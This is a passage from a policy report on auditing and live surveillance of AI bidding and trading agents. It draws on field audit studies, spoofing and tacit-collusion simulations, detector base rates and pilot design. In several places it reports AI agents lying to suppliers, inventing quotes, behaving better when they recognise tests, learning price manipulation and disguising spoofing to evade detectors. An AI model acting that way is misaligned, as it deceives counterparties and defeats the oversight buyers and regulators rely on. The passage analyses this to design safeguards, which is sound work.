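An auditor who finds that Northway's agent invents service records helps the utility only by reporting it, and an auditor hired by Northway has a reason to keep quiet. The strongest evidence comes from studies of factories, village roads, municipalities and purchasing offices. None of these studies involves AI, but unlike mock tenders, they measure whether auditors tell the truth and whether the people they audit behave better as a result.

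### When a firm pays its own auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The firm visits three times, measures pollutants and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a textile factory, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

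Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. A random half kept the old system. For the others, the experimenters made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
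4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it when measured again. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

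The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop was not due to better firms.

Factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to respond harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

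Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody randomised its timing. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. A buyer who adopted only the central fund might therefore get a much smaller improvement.

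### The threat of an audit, and what follows it

Indonesian villages that built roads with government money normally faced a 4% chance of an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in which 283 of 608 villages, chosen at random, were told before construction that government auditors would certainly come. Engineers later dug ten holes in each finished road, measured the sand, rock and gravel, and compared the estimated cost of materials and labour with what the village claimed to have spent.

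About 27.7% of the money was missing in ordinary villages and 19.2% in those that expected an audit. That is a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, though other ways of analysing the data put it between about five and nine. Most of the villages expecting an audit hadn't yet had one when the engineers arrived, and the few that had did no better than the rest, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses.

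Each audit cost $335 and reduced missing money by about $468. After counting longer-lasting roads, villagers' time and the cost of raising taxes, Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found fault in 90% of villages, but mostly with paperwork, and such findings rarely prove theft. Half the villages had kept their expense ledgers incorrectly, and 38% had not followed the tendering procedure. The main threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read their results aloud at a public meeting. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years.

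People often considered the auditing agency corrupt, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The agency's findings still contained useful information, since villages with better scores for record-keeping had less money missing.

In Brazil, the federal comptroller began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003, and had audited 1,949 of them by 2015. Because the lottery chose some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the previously audited places, which were also 20% more likely to see legal action such as a police crackdown or a conviction. The 8% figure is based on the number of corrupt acts rather than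 the amount of missing money, so it isn't directly comparable with the Indonesian result.

A Brazilian audit takes 10 to 15 auditors one to two weeks. Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 a year per municipality. This includes the reduction in neighbouring municipalities, which became less corrupt when local media could report the audit next door. In their model, 72% of the reduction comes from mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less from fear of losing elections.

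Other research on the Brazilian audits is less encouraging. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied bureaucrats and found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. Avis and colleagues, by contrast, found less corruption but no reduction in mismanagement. The audits probably did some good, but it is less clear what they improved.

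### When audits push people towards something worse

Chile's national comptroller used a secret score, based largely on size, to help decide which public bodies to audit in 2011 and 2012. Bodies scoring just above a cut-off were more likely to be audited than very similar ones just below it. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) use this difference and records of millions of purchases to estimate the effects of an audit.

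Audited bodies bought less through open auctions and more through direct contracts, in which officials choose the supplier themselves. They justified more than half of the shift as "emergency" buying. Small firms, local firms and existing suppliers won more contracts, and there are signs that prices rose. The comptroller had expected that audits, if they had any effect, would encourage auctions.

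The reason seems to be the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. If an honest official has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each check, an auction that gets all 53 checks has a 66% chance of at least one fault, while a direct contract that gets six has an 11% chance. In a sample of 105 contracts, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many faults.

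Formal punishment was rare, but officials still feared bad findings. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% rated the overall consequences of a bad finding as at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. According to the same survey, Chilean audits last about two months and disrupt the office very little, so the larger harm may be the lost competition.

The Indonesian audits also seem to have shifted some misconduct into hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. The average for all households was 30%. Hiring relatives can be innocent, and Olken treats the evidence of nepotism as only suggestive.

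An audit can also weaken other checks. Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that encouraging villagers to take part greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in villages with one. People may leave the checking to the official auditor.

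AI agents create similar risks. If an auditor reads every message a purchasing agent sends but only the final contract a human buyer signs, staff have a reason to handle awkward negotiations themselves by phone. Vendors also have a reason to keep fewer logs, since logs give the auditor more to criticise. A utility that sees an audit certificate in Northway's bid may not call Northway's past customers.

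Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sampling the same number of steps under each procedure, examining officials' reasons for avoiding auctions, and reducing penalties for minor slips in auctions. An auditor of AI agents could count a missing transcript as a failed check, so that deleting logs doesn't improve an agent's score.

### Third-party AI auditing in 2026

Outside testing of AI systems is still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, argues that even the best third-party assessments lack features that are standard in established industries, such as independent auditors with extensive access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Current practice is roughly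 at the lowest level, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

The institute in that headline is AVERI, which Miles Brundage co-founded. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank whose goal is to make third-party auditing of leading AI developers effective and universal. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a factory paying its own auditor, because the donors are individuals and AVERI's stated purpose is to promote auditing, not to sell certificates. An organisation that issues audit verdicts should still disclose such donations.

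The law may eventually require independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people think the EU's AI Act and its code of practice already imply a need for such audits. Part of that argument rests on the Act's postponed high-risk rules, which don't mention bargaining or scoring tenders. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI (2026) has proposed a federal law that would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and add "independent assurance" that they comply. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a law should also specify who chooses the auditor and who pays.

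One popular idea is to have a public body inspect the auditors. Altiorem's summary *Frontier AI auditing* describes a proposal for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accounting firms that audit US public companies. This would help with re-checking, but the PCAOB model still lets companies hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market where the audited firm didn't hire the auditor.

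A public purchasing agency could go further by adapting the whole Gujarat scheme to AI bidding agents and sharing the cost among many buyers.

| In Gujarat | For bidding agents |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The agency draws the auditor from an approved list |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Vendors pay into the fund, whatever the result |
| Surprise repeats of 20% of readings | A second team reruns 20% of audits on a stored copy of the agent |
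| Bonus for accuracy | Auditors earn more when the second team confirms their results |

An auditor who falsified five reports under this scheme would have a 67% chance of facing at least one re-check. The agency could also send auditors an agent with a known fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which an employer secretly changes something to test a monitor. This is hard to do with a factory's pollution, but AuditBench showed that it is feasible with AI models.

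Auditors should also choose their own evidence. In one part of Olken's experiment, villagers received anonymous comment forms about the road project. The forms reduced missing spending when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did. Forms handed out by the heads also came back with more favourable answers. A vendor who picks which customers an auditor may interview could influence the audit in the same way.

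Random assignment needs enough good auditors, and few people may be able to test an AI agent properly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's systems. An auditor of AI agents could stay with one vendor for several versions of its agent before another auditor takes over.

### What may not carry over to software

An audit of a bargaining agent can cover thousands of customers who use the same agent, so an expensive audit is easier to justify than it is for a single Indonesian road. This holds only if the customers' copies are alike, and a customer who changes the agent's instructions or tools may also change its behaviour. An audit of the underlying model therefore can't replace an audit of the agent that a company builds with it.

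The engineering colleges that re-checked factories in Gujarat could expect to find much the same boiler ten days later, but a vendor can replace an AI agent's model overnight. A re-check is therefore fair only if it uses the version the auditor tested, and a certificate should expire when that version changes. Before a small update, the vendor could ask the auditor to rerun a short set of tests.

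Sending engineers back to a factory costs money, which is one reason to repeat only a fifth of the readings. Rerunning a mock tender costs far less, so the second team could perhaps repeat every audit. But the vendor can run mock tenders in private just as cheaply, and submit the agent only once it passes.

Gujarati factories knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have switched on their pollution filters for the day, much as an AI agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Olken's engineers avoided this problem by digging up the finished road. An auditor could similarly take a random sample of an AI agent's completed negotiations and compare its claims with the facts it had at the time. Firms should know that audits will happen, because that knowledge deterred theft in Indonesia, but not which deals the auditor will pick.

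**Sanctions.** Village heads feared shame and losing elections, and Brazilian mayors feared prosecution. An AI agent has no money or office to lose. A warning about audits might still influence some agents, since Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to consider the risk of punishment in Andon Labs' tests. But a vendor can delete the warning, and the next model may ignore it. Working through the principal is more dependable, because the principal can retrain the agent, change its instructions or stop using it.

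That principal may also learn to hide misconduct better. Avis and colleagues tested for this among Brazilian mayors and found no support for it. Software could be different, because a vendor can train an agent directly on the tests it failed.

Copying also changes how large a penalty has to be. Suppose an agent invents rival quotes in 100,000 negotiations and gains $50 each time, or $5 million in total. A $10,000 fine for the one lie an auditor finds would deter nobody. The penalty should depend on how many deals the faulty version made and how often it lied in a random sample of them.

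## Watching live markets and stopping agents

Live surveillance covers what an agent does once it is in use, including new versions and situations that no audit tested. In the pump tender, a monitor that linked the $5 million bid to Northway's owner could have stopped the award before the county overpaid.

### From a log entry to a halt

A useful log for a trading agent records the time of every order, change and cancellation, the account it came from, the agent's version, and what the agent had read when it acted. It should also include rejected orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested trading agents in a simulated market with two kinds of control. A gate checks an order before it reaches the market and may reject it, while a detector looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. If a gate blocks every attempt by an agent to trade with itself, the detector will find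 no such trades, and a regulator who reads only the accepted orders will see none of the attempts.

Each order must also be traceable to a principal. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes research on data from a Brazilian brokerage in which each trader had a consistent but anonymous identifier. These identifiers let an expert-designed decision tree flag likely spoofing. But one brokerage's identifiers can't link a trader's accounts at two brokerages, so they could miss a manipulator who places fake orders through one and real orders through the other. An identifier for AI agents would therefore have to work across brokers and identify both the principal and the agent's version. In a tender, the buyer needs to know who owns each bidder.

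A typical spoofing rule in the simulated market flags a trader who places an unusually large order near the best price, trades on the other side of the market, and then cancels the large order, mostly unfilled, within three minutes of placing it. Another rule flags any trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller, because such trades can make a market look busier than it is. An alert from either rule does not show that the trader intended to mislead anyone.

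Compliance staff at the broker or exchange usually review alerts first and pass serious cases to a regulator. Where they work determines what they can see and stop.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent's instructions, inputs and written reasoning | The agent |
| Broker | Orders from its own customers | A customer's account |
| Exchange | All orders on its own market | One broker's orders, or all trading in a share |
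| Regulator | Records from many brokers and exchanges | A firm's permission to trade |
| Public buyer | All bids in its own tenders | The award |

The principal can see the most but has the least reason to report a problem. Brokers may see very little beyond the orders. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood classifies the agents customers connect as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

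### Trading agents that learn to manipulate

Several simulations show that a trading agent can learn to manipulate prices when its only goal is profit. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent by trial and error in a market where large trades move the price less per share than small ones. For example, nine purchases of one share each might raise the price by nine cents, while a single sale of nine shares lowers it by three. A trader can exploit this by buying and selling at different speeds, ending with no shares and a profit. The agent found such strategies from limited data, without knowing the market's rules. When prices were very volatile, neither the agent nor a conventional method could find any.

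Manipulation can also pay off outside the market where it happens. A financial benchmark is a reference figure, such as an average share price, that determines what other contracts pay. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a trader with outside holdings tied to a benchmark. In some versions, the trader learned its strategy by trial and error. Manipulation lowered the trader's gains in the market itself but raised the value of its holdings by more. The market and anyone with the opposite holdings were worse off.

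Suppose an agent loses $30,000 by overpaying for shares, and its purchases raise the benchmark by five cents. If its principal owns a contract that pays $10,000 for each cent the benchmark rises, the principal gains $20,000 overall. The exchange sees only a trader losing money, which looks more like incompetence than manipulation, so an investigator also needs to know what the principal owns elsewhere.

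Agents may also manipulate a market together without exchanging a message. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises experiments with simulated speculators that learn which action pays best in each situation and plan ahead. The underlying paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, adds trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $104. The speculators buy heavily and push the price to $107, which attracts the trend-followers. The speculators then sell, and the price falls back to $104.

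Goldstein says regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent before they treat such behaviour as collusion. These agents leave no evidence of either, so market monitors would have to look for accounts that repeatedly build up and sell off positions together. Goldstein also argues that the results should carry over to real markets because AI agents can't tell an experiment from a real market. That is reasonable for the simple learning programs in these experiments, but some language models can recognise a test. Real trend-followers might also change their approach after losing money a few times.

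The evidence on language models is more reassuring. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate trading tasks in 1,680 sessions, and no session triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts came from agents trading with themselves, apparently by accident, when a new order matched one of their own earlier quotes. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it had to quote both buying and selling prices and no gate was in place. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Sonnet also refused all 240 requests to design spoofing strategies that would escape detection.

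This covers only two models from one developer, and a firm could still train an agent purely on profit. Real markets may also have the conditions for an agent to learn spoofing. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derived a test for when a learning algorithm will discover spoofing and found that conditions on Nasdaq were favorable to it.

### When spoofers adapt to the detector

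A detector may stop working once manipulators learn what it looks for. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman simulated a manipulator and a detector adapting to each other. They started with a program that placed large fake buy orders to raise the price before selling, and a detector that recognised those orders. A second program then learned to disguise the fake orders as those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. Wang and Wellman retrained the detector on the disguised orders and repeated the process twice more.

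| Strategy | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on the price | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | – | 100% | 100% | 411 |
| First disguise | 0.6% | 100% | 50% | 362 |
| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 30% | 310 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 22% | 303 |
| Same trading plan, no fake orders | – | – | 0% | 324 |

Each disguise evaded the existing detector almost completely but weakened the manipulation. To look like a market maker, the spoofer had to place smaller orders and spread them over more prices. More of its fake orders were also filled, leaving it with trades it didn't want. From the second disguise on, spoofing earned no more than trading without fake orders.

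This suggests that a detector can reduce the harm even when it catches nobody, provided the regulator keeps retraining it. But the disguising program may have been a weak opponent, because it was trained to fool the detector while keeping its orders close to the original ones, not to make money. An adaptive adversary trained to maximise profit might preserve more of the manipulation's effect, and Wang and Wellman leave open whether a cleverer disguise could do so. Retraining also needs examples of the new disguise, which a real regulator gets only after someone has recognised it.

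Changing how a market works can also make spoofing less effective. In a talk, Xintong Wang described two such designs. One hides part of the list of waiting orders, so that fake orders influence fewer people and the manipulator runs a greater risk of having to honour them. This also puts honest traders at a disadvantage, because they see less of the real supply and demand. The other design matches orders in batches at set times instead of continuously.

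### Screens for bids meant to lose

A cover bid is one that a firm submits intending to lose, so that the chosen winner appears to face competition. A single losing bid proves nothing, because every tender has losers. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, look for repeated patterns in 200,065 contracts from district offices of the Philippine public works department between 2017 and 2025. Their screen needs only the names of the bidders and the winner:

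1. For each office and three-year period, it finds every pair of bidders that entered at least three tenders together.
2. It counts how many of those tenders each one won.
3. It calculates how likely that record would be if every bidder in a tender had the same chance of winning.
4. It reports the pair if luck is a very unlikely explanation and the winner won at least three times.

Suppose two firms met in 12 tenders, each with three bidders. By luck alone, either firm would win about four, and the odds against a given firm winning ten or more are about 1,800 to one. These odds depend heavily on the number of bidders. A firm has a one-in-eight chance of winning three tenders out of three by luck if each has two bidders, but only a one-in-3,375 chance if each has 15.

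The researchers tested 245,368 possible relationships. An ordinary 5% threshold for each would have flagged thousands by chance, so they used a stricter standard, designed to keep chance results to about 5% of those reported, and still found 8,728. In one office, two firms entered 171 of the same tenders, of which one firm won 164 and the other won none. Nationally, 22% of the contested tenders that the screen could assess had a winner that had repeatedly beaten one of the losers.

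Public investigations provide a rough check on the screen. Official referrals and charges named ten district offices, and the screen found at least one suspicious pair in each. But it also found such pairs in 138 of the other 186 offices, so this result alone is weak evidence that the screen works. Villamil and Kertész suggest that investigators start with the 10% of offices where such pairs affect the most tenders. That group of 20 offices includes two of the three that the department referred for bid rigging. If three offices were drawn at random, at least two would be in the group about 3% of the time. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to measure the screen's accuracy.

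The screen can't prove collusion, because its calculation assumes that all bidders are equally competitive. A firm that honestly wins 60% of its three-bidder tenders because its costs are lower will eventually look suspicious beside every regular rival. The 5% standard doesn't prevent this, because it limits only flags caused by luck. To distinguish collusion from a competitive advantage, investigators need evidence about costs, ownership and payments. One state witness in the Philippines, a former public works official, described payments known as *sahod*, or "salary", to losing contractors, but also acknowledged that some bidders were legitimate.

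An office with no flagged pairs may still have collusion. Firms can agree not to bid against one another, or take turns winning, and the screen may miss both. Single-bidder tenders were about twice as common in markets without a flagged pair as in markets with a flagged pair.

The screen would also miss Northway's shell company, because the company bid only once. The Philippine records don't show whether any firm used an AI agent, but a future screen could include that information. If two supposed rivals use the same agent under the same account, investigators have good reason to look at them first.

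### Why most alerts can be wrong

Like the monitors that read an agent's activations, even an accurate detector of misleading bids produces mostly false alarms when such bids are rare. Suppose 1% of bids mislead the buyer, and a detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of honest bids. Out of 10,000 bids, 100 are misleading and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged bids are misleading.

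The answer depends heavily on how common misleading bids are, and nobody has measured that for AI agents in real tenders.

| Share of bids that mislead | Misleading bids flagged, per 10,000 bids | Honest bids flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

If 1% of bids are misleading, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 5% of honest bids will be right about only 17% of the bids it flags. Cutting false alarms to 1% of honest bids would raise that figure to about 50%. A buyer choosing between two detectors should therefore ask about false alarms first.

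A second check of the flagged bids also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it flags 81 of the 90 misleading bids and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 77% of the bids flagged twice are misleading. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 misleading bids, up from ten with one check. Phoning a bidder's past customers might be independent enough to serve as the second check.

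False alarms fall mostly on firms that bid often. An honest firm that submits 50 bids a year has a 92% chance of at least one flag, so a rule that excludes any flagged bidder would soon exclude most regular bidders. A flag is a good reason to make a phone call or ask for a document.

Detectors in trading have the same problem. Nandi and colleagues tested a learned detector that caught all 2,400 sessions of a kind of manipulation that the ordinary rules missed, but it also flagged 15% of sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. If all honest traders were flagged at that rate, and 1% of sessions were manipulative, only about 6% of alerts would be right. An exchange that halted every flagged trader would drive away the market makers that make it easy to buy and sell.

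### What the rules require in late 2026

A kill switch stops one agent or firm, while a circuit breaker pauses trading in a share or a whole market. The European Union requires both under its MiFID II directive and accompanying detailed regulations. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using or substantially updating it. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

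These rules define algorithmic trading broadly enough to include AI agents. But the duties apply to investment firms, so a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account probably isn't bound by them. The rules don't cover bids for public contracts. A kill switch also can't reverse a completed trade, so a firm that stops its agent still owns whatever the agent has bought.

The Bank of England is considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, raised the possibility as a question to study in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, contrasts the speech with years of insistence that existing rules were enough. Adrian (2026),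 of the International Monetary Fund, warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets.

On 23 June, seven Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about agentic trading to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Finder reports that they asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. The letter requests information and creates no new duties. Meanwhile, Robinhood's disclosures leave customers with all the risk of their agents' trades.

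A simulation supports the concern about agents acting together. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that three language models sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. With 400 agents behaving this way, the simulated market crashed in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs. It normally starts only after a price has stayed at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, which may be too slow when agents all sell at once.

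Two other controls did prevent the crash. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other enforced loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena found neither control in the code of the seven academic trading systems they inspected. That code couldn't place real orders, so a firm using it might add the controls later. But Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

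### Human approval, limits and delays

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every deal. That person may notice an unknown supplier or a price that makes no sense, and someone is clearly responsible for the decision. A manipulated agent also can't spend money alone. Robinhood requires this approval by default.

Breeden doubts that people can check everything an agent does. Each agent in Nandi and colleagues' simulation made a decision every minute, which would mean 390 decisions in a US trading day. If a person needs 20 seconds to check each decision, supervising three agents takes the whole day without a break. After several hundred ordinary orders, that person may also stop reading them carefully.

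A water utility that buys pumps about once a decade loses little by waiting another week for a person to approve the purchase. Human approval is therefore practical for large tenders, but not for fast trading. Most purchases that firms now delegate to agents fall between the two.

**Spending limits.** An agent can make small purchases alone and ask for approval above a set amount. But people plan around such limits, and agents may learn to do the same. Philippine district offices could approve projects only up to a ceiling, which rose to 150 million pesos for some offices in late 2022. Villamil and Kertész found that at most 20 contested contracts a year had budgets within 5% below that amount before the increase, compared with 91 in 2023 and 408 in 2024. Some of these projects may have needed that much money, but the cluster suggests that officials chose budgets to stay under the ceiling.

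An agent with a $10,000 limit could split an $18,000 purchase in two to stay under the limit. The limit should therefore cover everything the agent spends with a supplier in a month, and staff should check a random sample of the smaller deals. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a planted instruction might persuade the agent to ignore one that exists only in its prompt.

**Limits on orders** can block more useful trading than necessary. In Nandi and colleagues' simulation, a set of gates ended Sonnet's trades with itself but reduced its useful trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that the gates rejected, only 16 would have caused such a trade. Another 63 broke a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once. A broker should measure how much useful trading each limit blocks, because it might be able to relax the limit on quotes and keep the rest.

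**Delays.** A short hold on unusually large payments gives a person time to intervene without having to approve everything else. Holds suit purchasing better than trading, where a late order can miss the price or leave a firm exposed to a loss. EU procurement law already requires a similar delay for larger contracts, where the buyer must usually wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing so that losing bidders can object.

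Ten days would be long enough for the water utility to look up who owns the company behind the $5 million bid. If it then threw out that bid and recalculated the scores, Calder would win.

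## What evidence would justify requiring a safeguard

A regulator needs stronger evidence to require a safeguard than a single buyer needs to adopt one. The water utility could start phoning bidders' past customers tomorrow and stop if it didn't help. A regulator who required every public buyer to do the same would burden thousands of honest firms and might find the rule hard to withdraw.

### Five questions and how to answer them

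| Question | Studies that can answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm occur outside simulations? | Incident reports, and checks on a random sample of real bids | Reports show that it happens, not how often |
| Does the safeguard reduce it? | A randomised pilot in real tenders | Takes years and hundreds of bids |
| Does it still work once manipulators adapt? | Simulations and mock tenders with paid attackers | Real attackers may be better |
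| What does it cost honest parties? | The same pilot, and experiments with people | Firms that never bid are hard to count |
| Is it better than enforcing existing fraud law? | A pilot with an extra group that gets more enforcement, or before-and-after comparisons | Two measures that both work are hard to tell apart |

The Brazilian fines show that some lawyers plant hidden text in court filings, but not how many do. If a regulator receives 40 reports of misleading bids in a year, the rate could be 4% of 1,000 bids or 0.04% of 100,000, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The regulator would have to check a random sample of bids to estimate the true rate.

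Many bad deals have innocent causes, so counting them isn't enough to justify requiring a safeguard either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment called Project Swap, in which AI agents traded books for 201 people. Participants scored 0.55 by their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, but 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents didn't know precisely what the participants wanted.

A simple before-and-after comparison costs little, but AI models change too quickly for it to show reliably whether a safeguard works. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 told suppliers no lies, but Fable 5 did. If a disclosure rule had taken effect between those tests, it would have seemed to cause lying. A better comparison includes a similar market that the rule doesn't cover. If misleading bids fall from 10% to 6% where the rule applies and from 10% to 8% elsewhere, the rule probably caused only two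 percentage points of the four-point drop.

Experiments with people take only weeks and can reveal a safeguard's side effects, as when disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers exaggerate more. But the participants usually play for small sums and have no reputation to lose.

Simulations are most useful for testing attacks and combinations of rules. Chen and colleagues simulated a market and measured how much each improvement added to an overall score. Making it easy to trade at a fair price added 0.37 when it came before the other improvements and nothing when it came last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. The value of a safeguard may also depend on what is already in place. A deposit could look useless if the buyer already phones every past customer and valuable if the buyer checks nothing, so a regulator should test it alongside the checks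 buyers already make.

Chen and colleagues also registered their predictions before running the simulation, and one of the main predictions failed. A regulator should require registration, especially when a company that sells the safeguard funds the study.

### A pilot in real tenders

Suppose a national purchasing agency wants to test a disclosure form. Each bidder must list every trial of its product, state how many failed, and have a director sign the list. The pilot could run as follows:

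1. **Enrol tenders.** Officials fix the specification and the buying procedure first. Otherwise they might avoid the form by switching to a direct contract, as Chilean officials did after audits.
2. **Assign them at random.** A computer gives half the tenders the form and leaves the other half with current practice. It assigns whole tenders, because all the bidders for one contract must face the same rules.
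3. **Award the contracts as usual.** Nobody makes extra checks at this stage, since those checks would be a second safeguard.
4. **Verify the claims after delivery.** Checkers phone test sites and past customers, look up certificates, and test the goods that the winner delivered.
5. **Count misleading bids.** A bid counts if it misstates or leaves out a fact that the bidder knew, and if correcting this would have changed its quality score by at least one point.
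6. **Compare the groups as assigned.** A tender stays in the form group even if an official forgot to send the form.

The checkers shouldn't know which group a bid came from, so a clerk first copies its claims into a standard list. The list must cover the same topics for every bid, because bidders who are required to make more claims have more chances to make a false one.

Losing bidders never deliver anything, and with four bids per tender they make up three quarters of the sample. The main comparison should therefore use only claims that checkers can verify for every bidder, such as how long twelve utilities have run a bidder's pump. Tests on delivered goods can serve as a second measure for winners. As a condition of bidding, every firm would have to let the agency contact its customers and test sites for two years.

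Under that condition, bidders know that someone will check their claims, and in Indonesia the expectation of an audit was enough to reduce missing money. The pilot would therefore probably record fewer misleading bids in both groups than ordinary tenders contain. It could also understate the form's effect if vendors bid in both groups. For example, if Northway retrains its agent because of the form, its bids in the group without the form may improve too.

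The agency should also record how many firms bid, how many of them are small, what they charge, and how many hours they spend on the form. A form that halves misleading bids could still leave buyers worse off if it drives away a quarter of bidders.

To test whether the form works against attackers who adapt to it, the agency could give them the full rules and pay them a prize for every misleading bid that wins a mock tender. Attackers shouldn't enter real tenders, because a fake bid could take a contract away from an honest firm.

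### How many bids the pilot needs

Suppose 10% of bids mislead under current practice, and the agency wants to know whether the form cuts this to 5%. Two conventions determine the sample size. A 5% significance level means that a useless form would appear to make a difference in only one pilot in twenty. Power of 80% means that a form which really does halve the rate would pass the test in four pilots out of five. The number of bids needed in each group is then

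n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

= (0.7301 + 0.3122)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 435

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates. The term with 1.96 sets how large a difference the agency must see before it rules out chance, and the term with 0.842 adds enough margin for a real effect to exceed that threshold 80% of the time.

This calculation treats every bid as independent, but bids in the same tender often resemble one another. All the bidders may exaggerate the same thing because the scoring formula rewards it, or several may use the same AI model. With m bids per tender and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four bids and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so the pilot needs 566 bids per group, or 142 tenders. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 827 bids, or 207 tenders.

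The starting rate, which is still unknown, matters even more.

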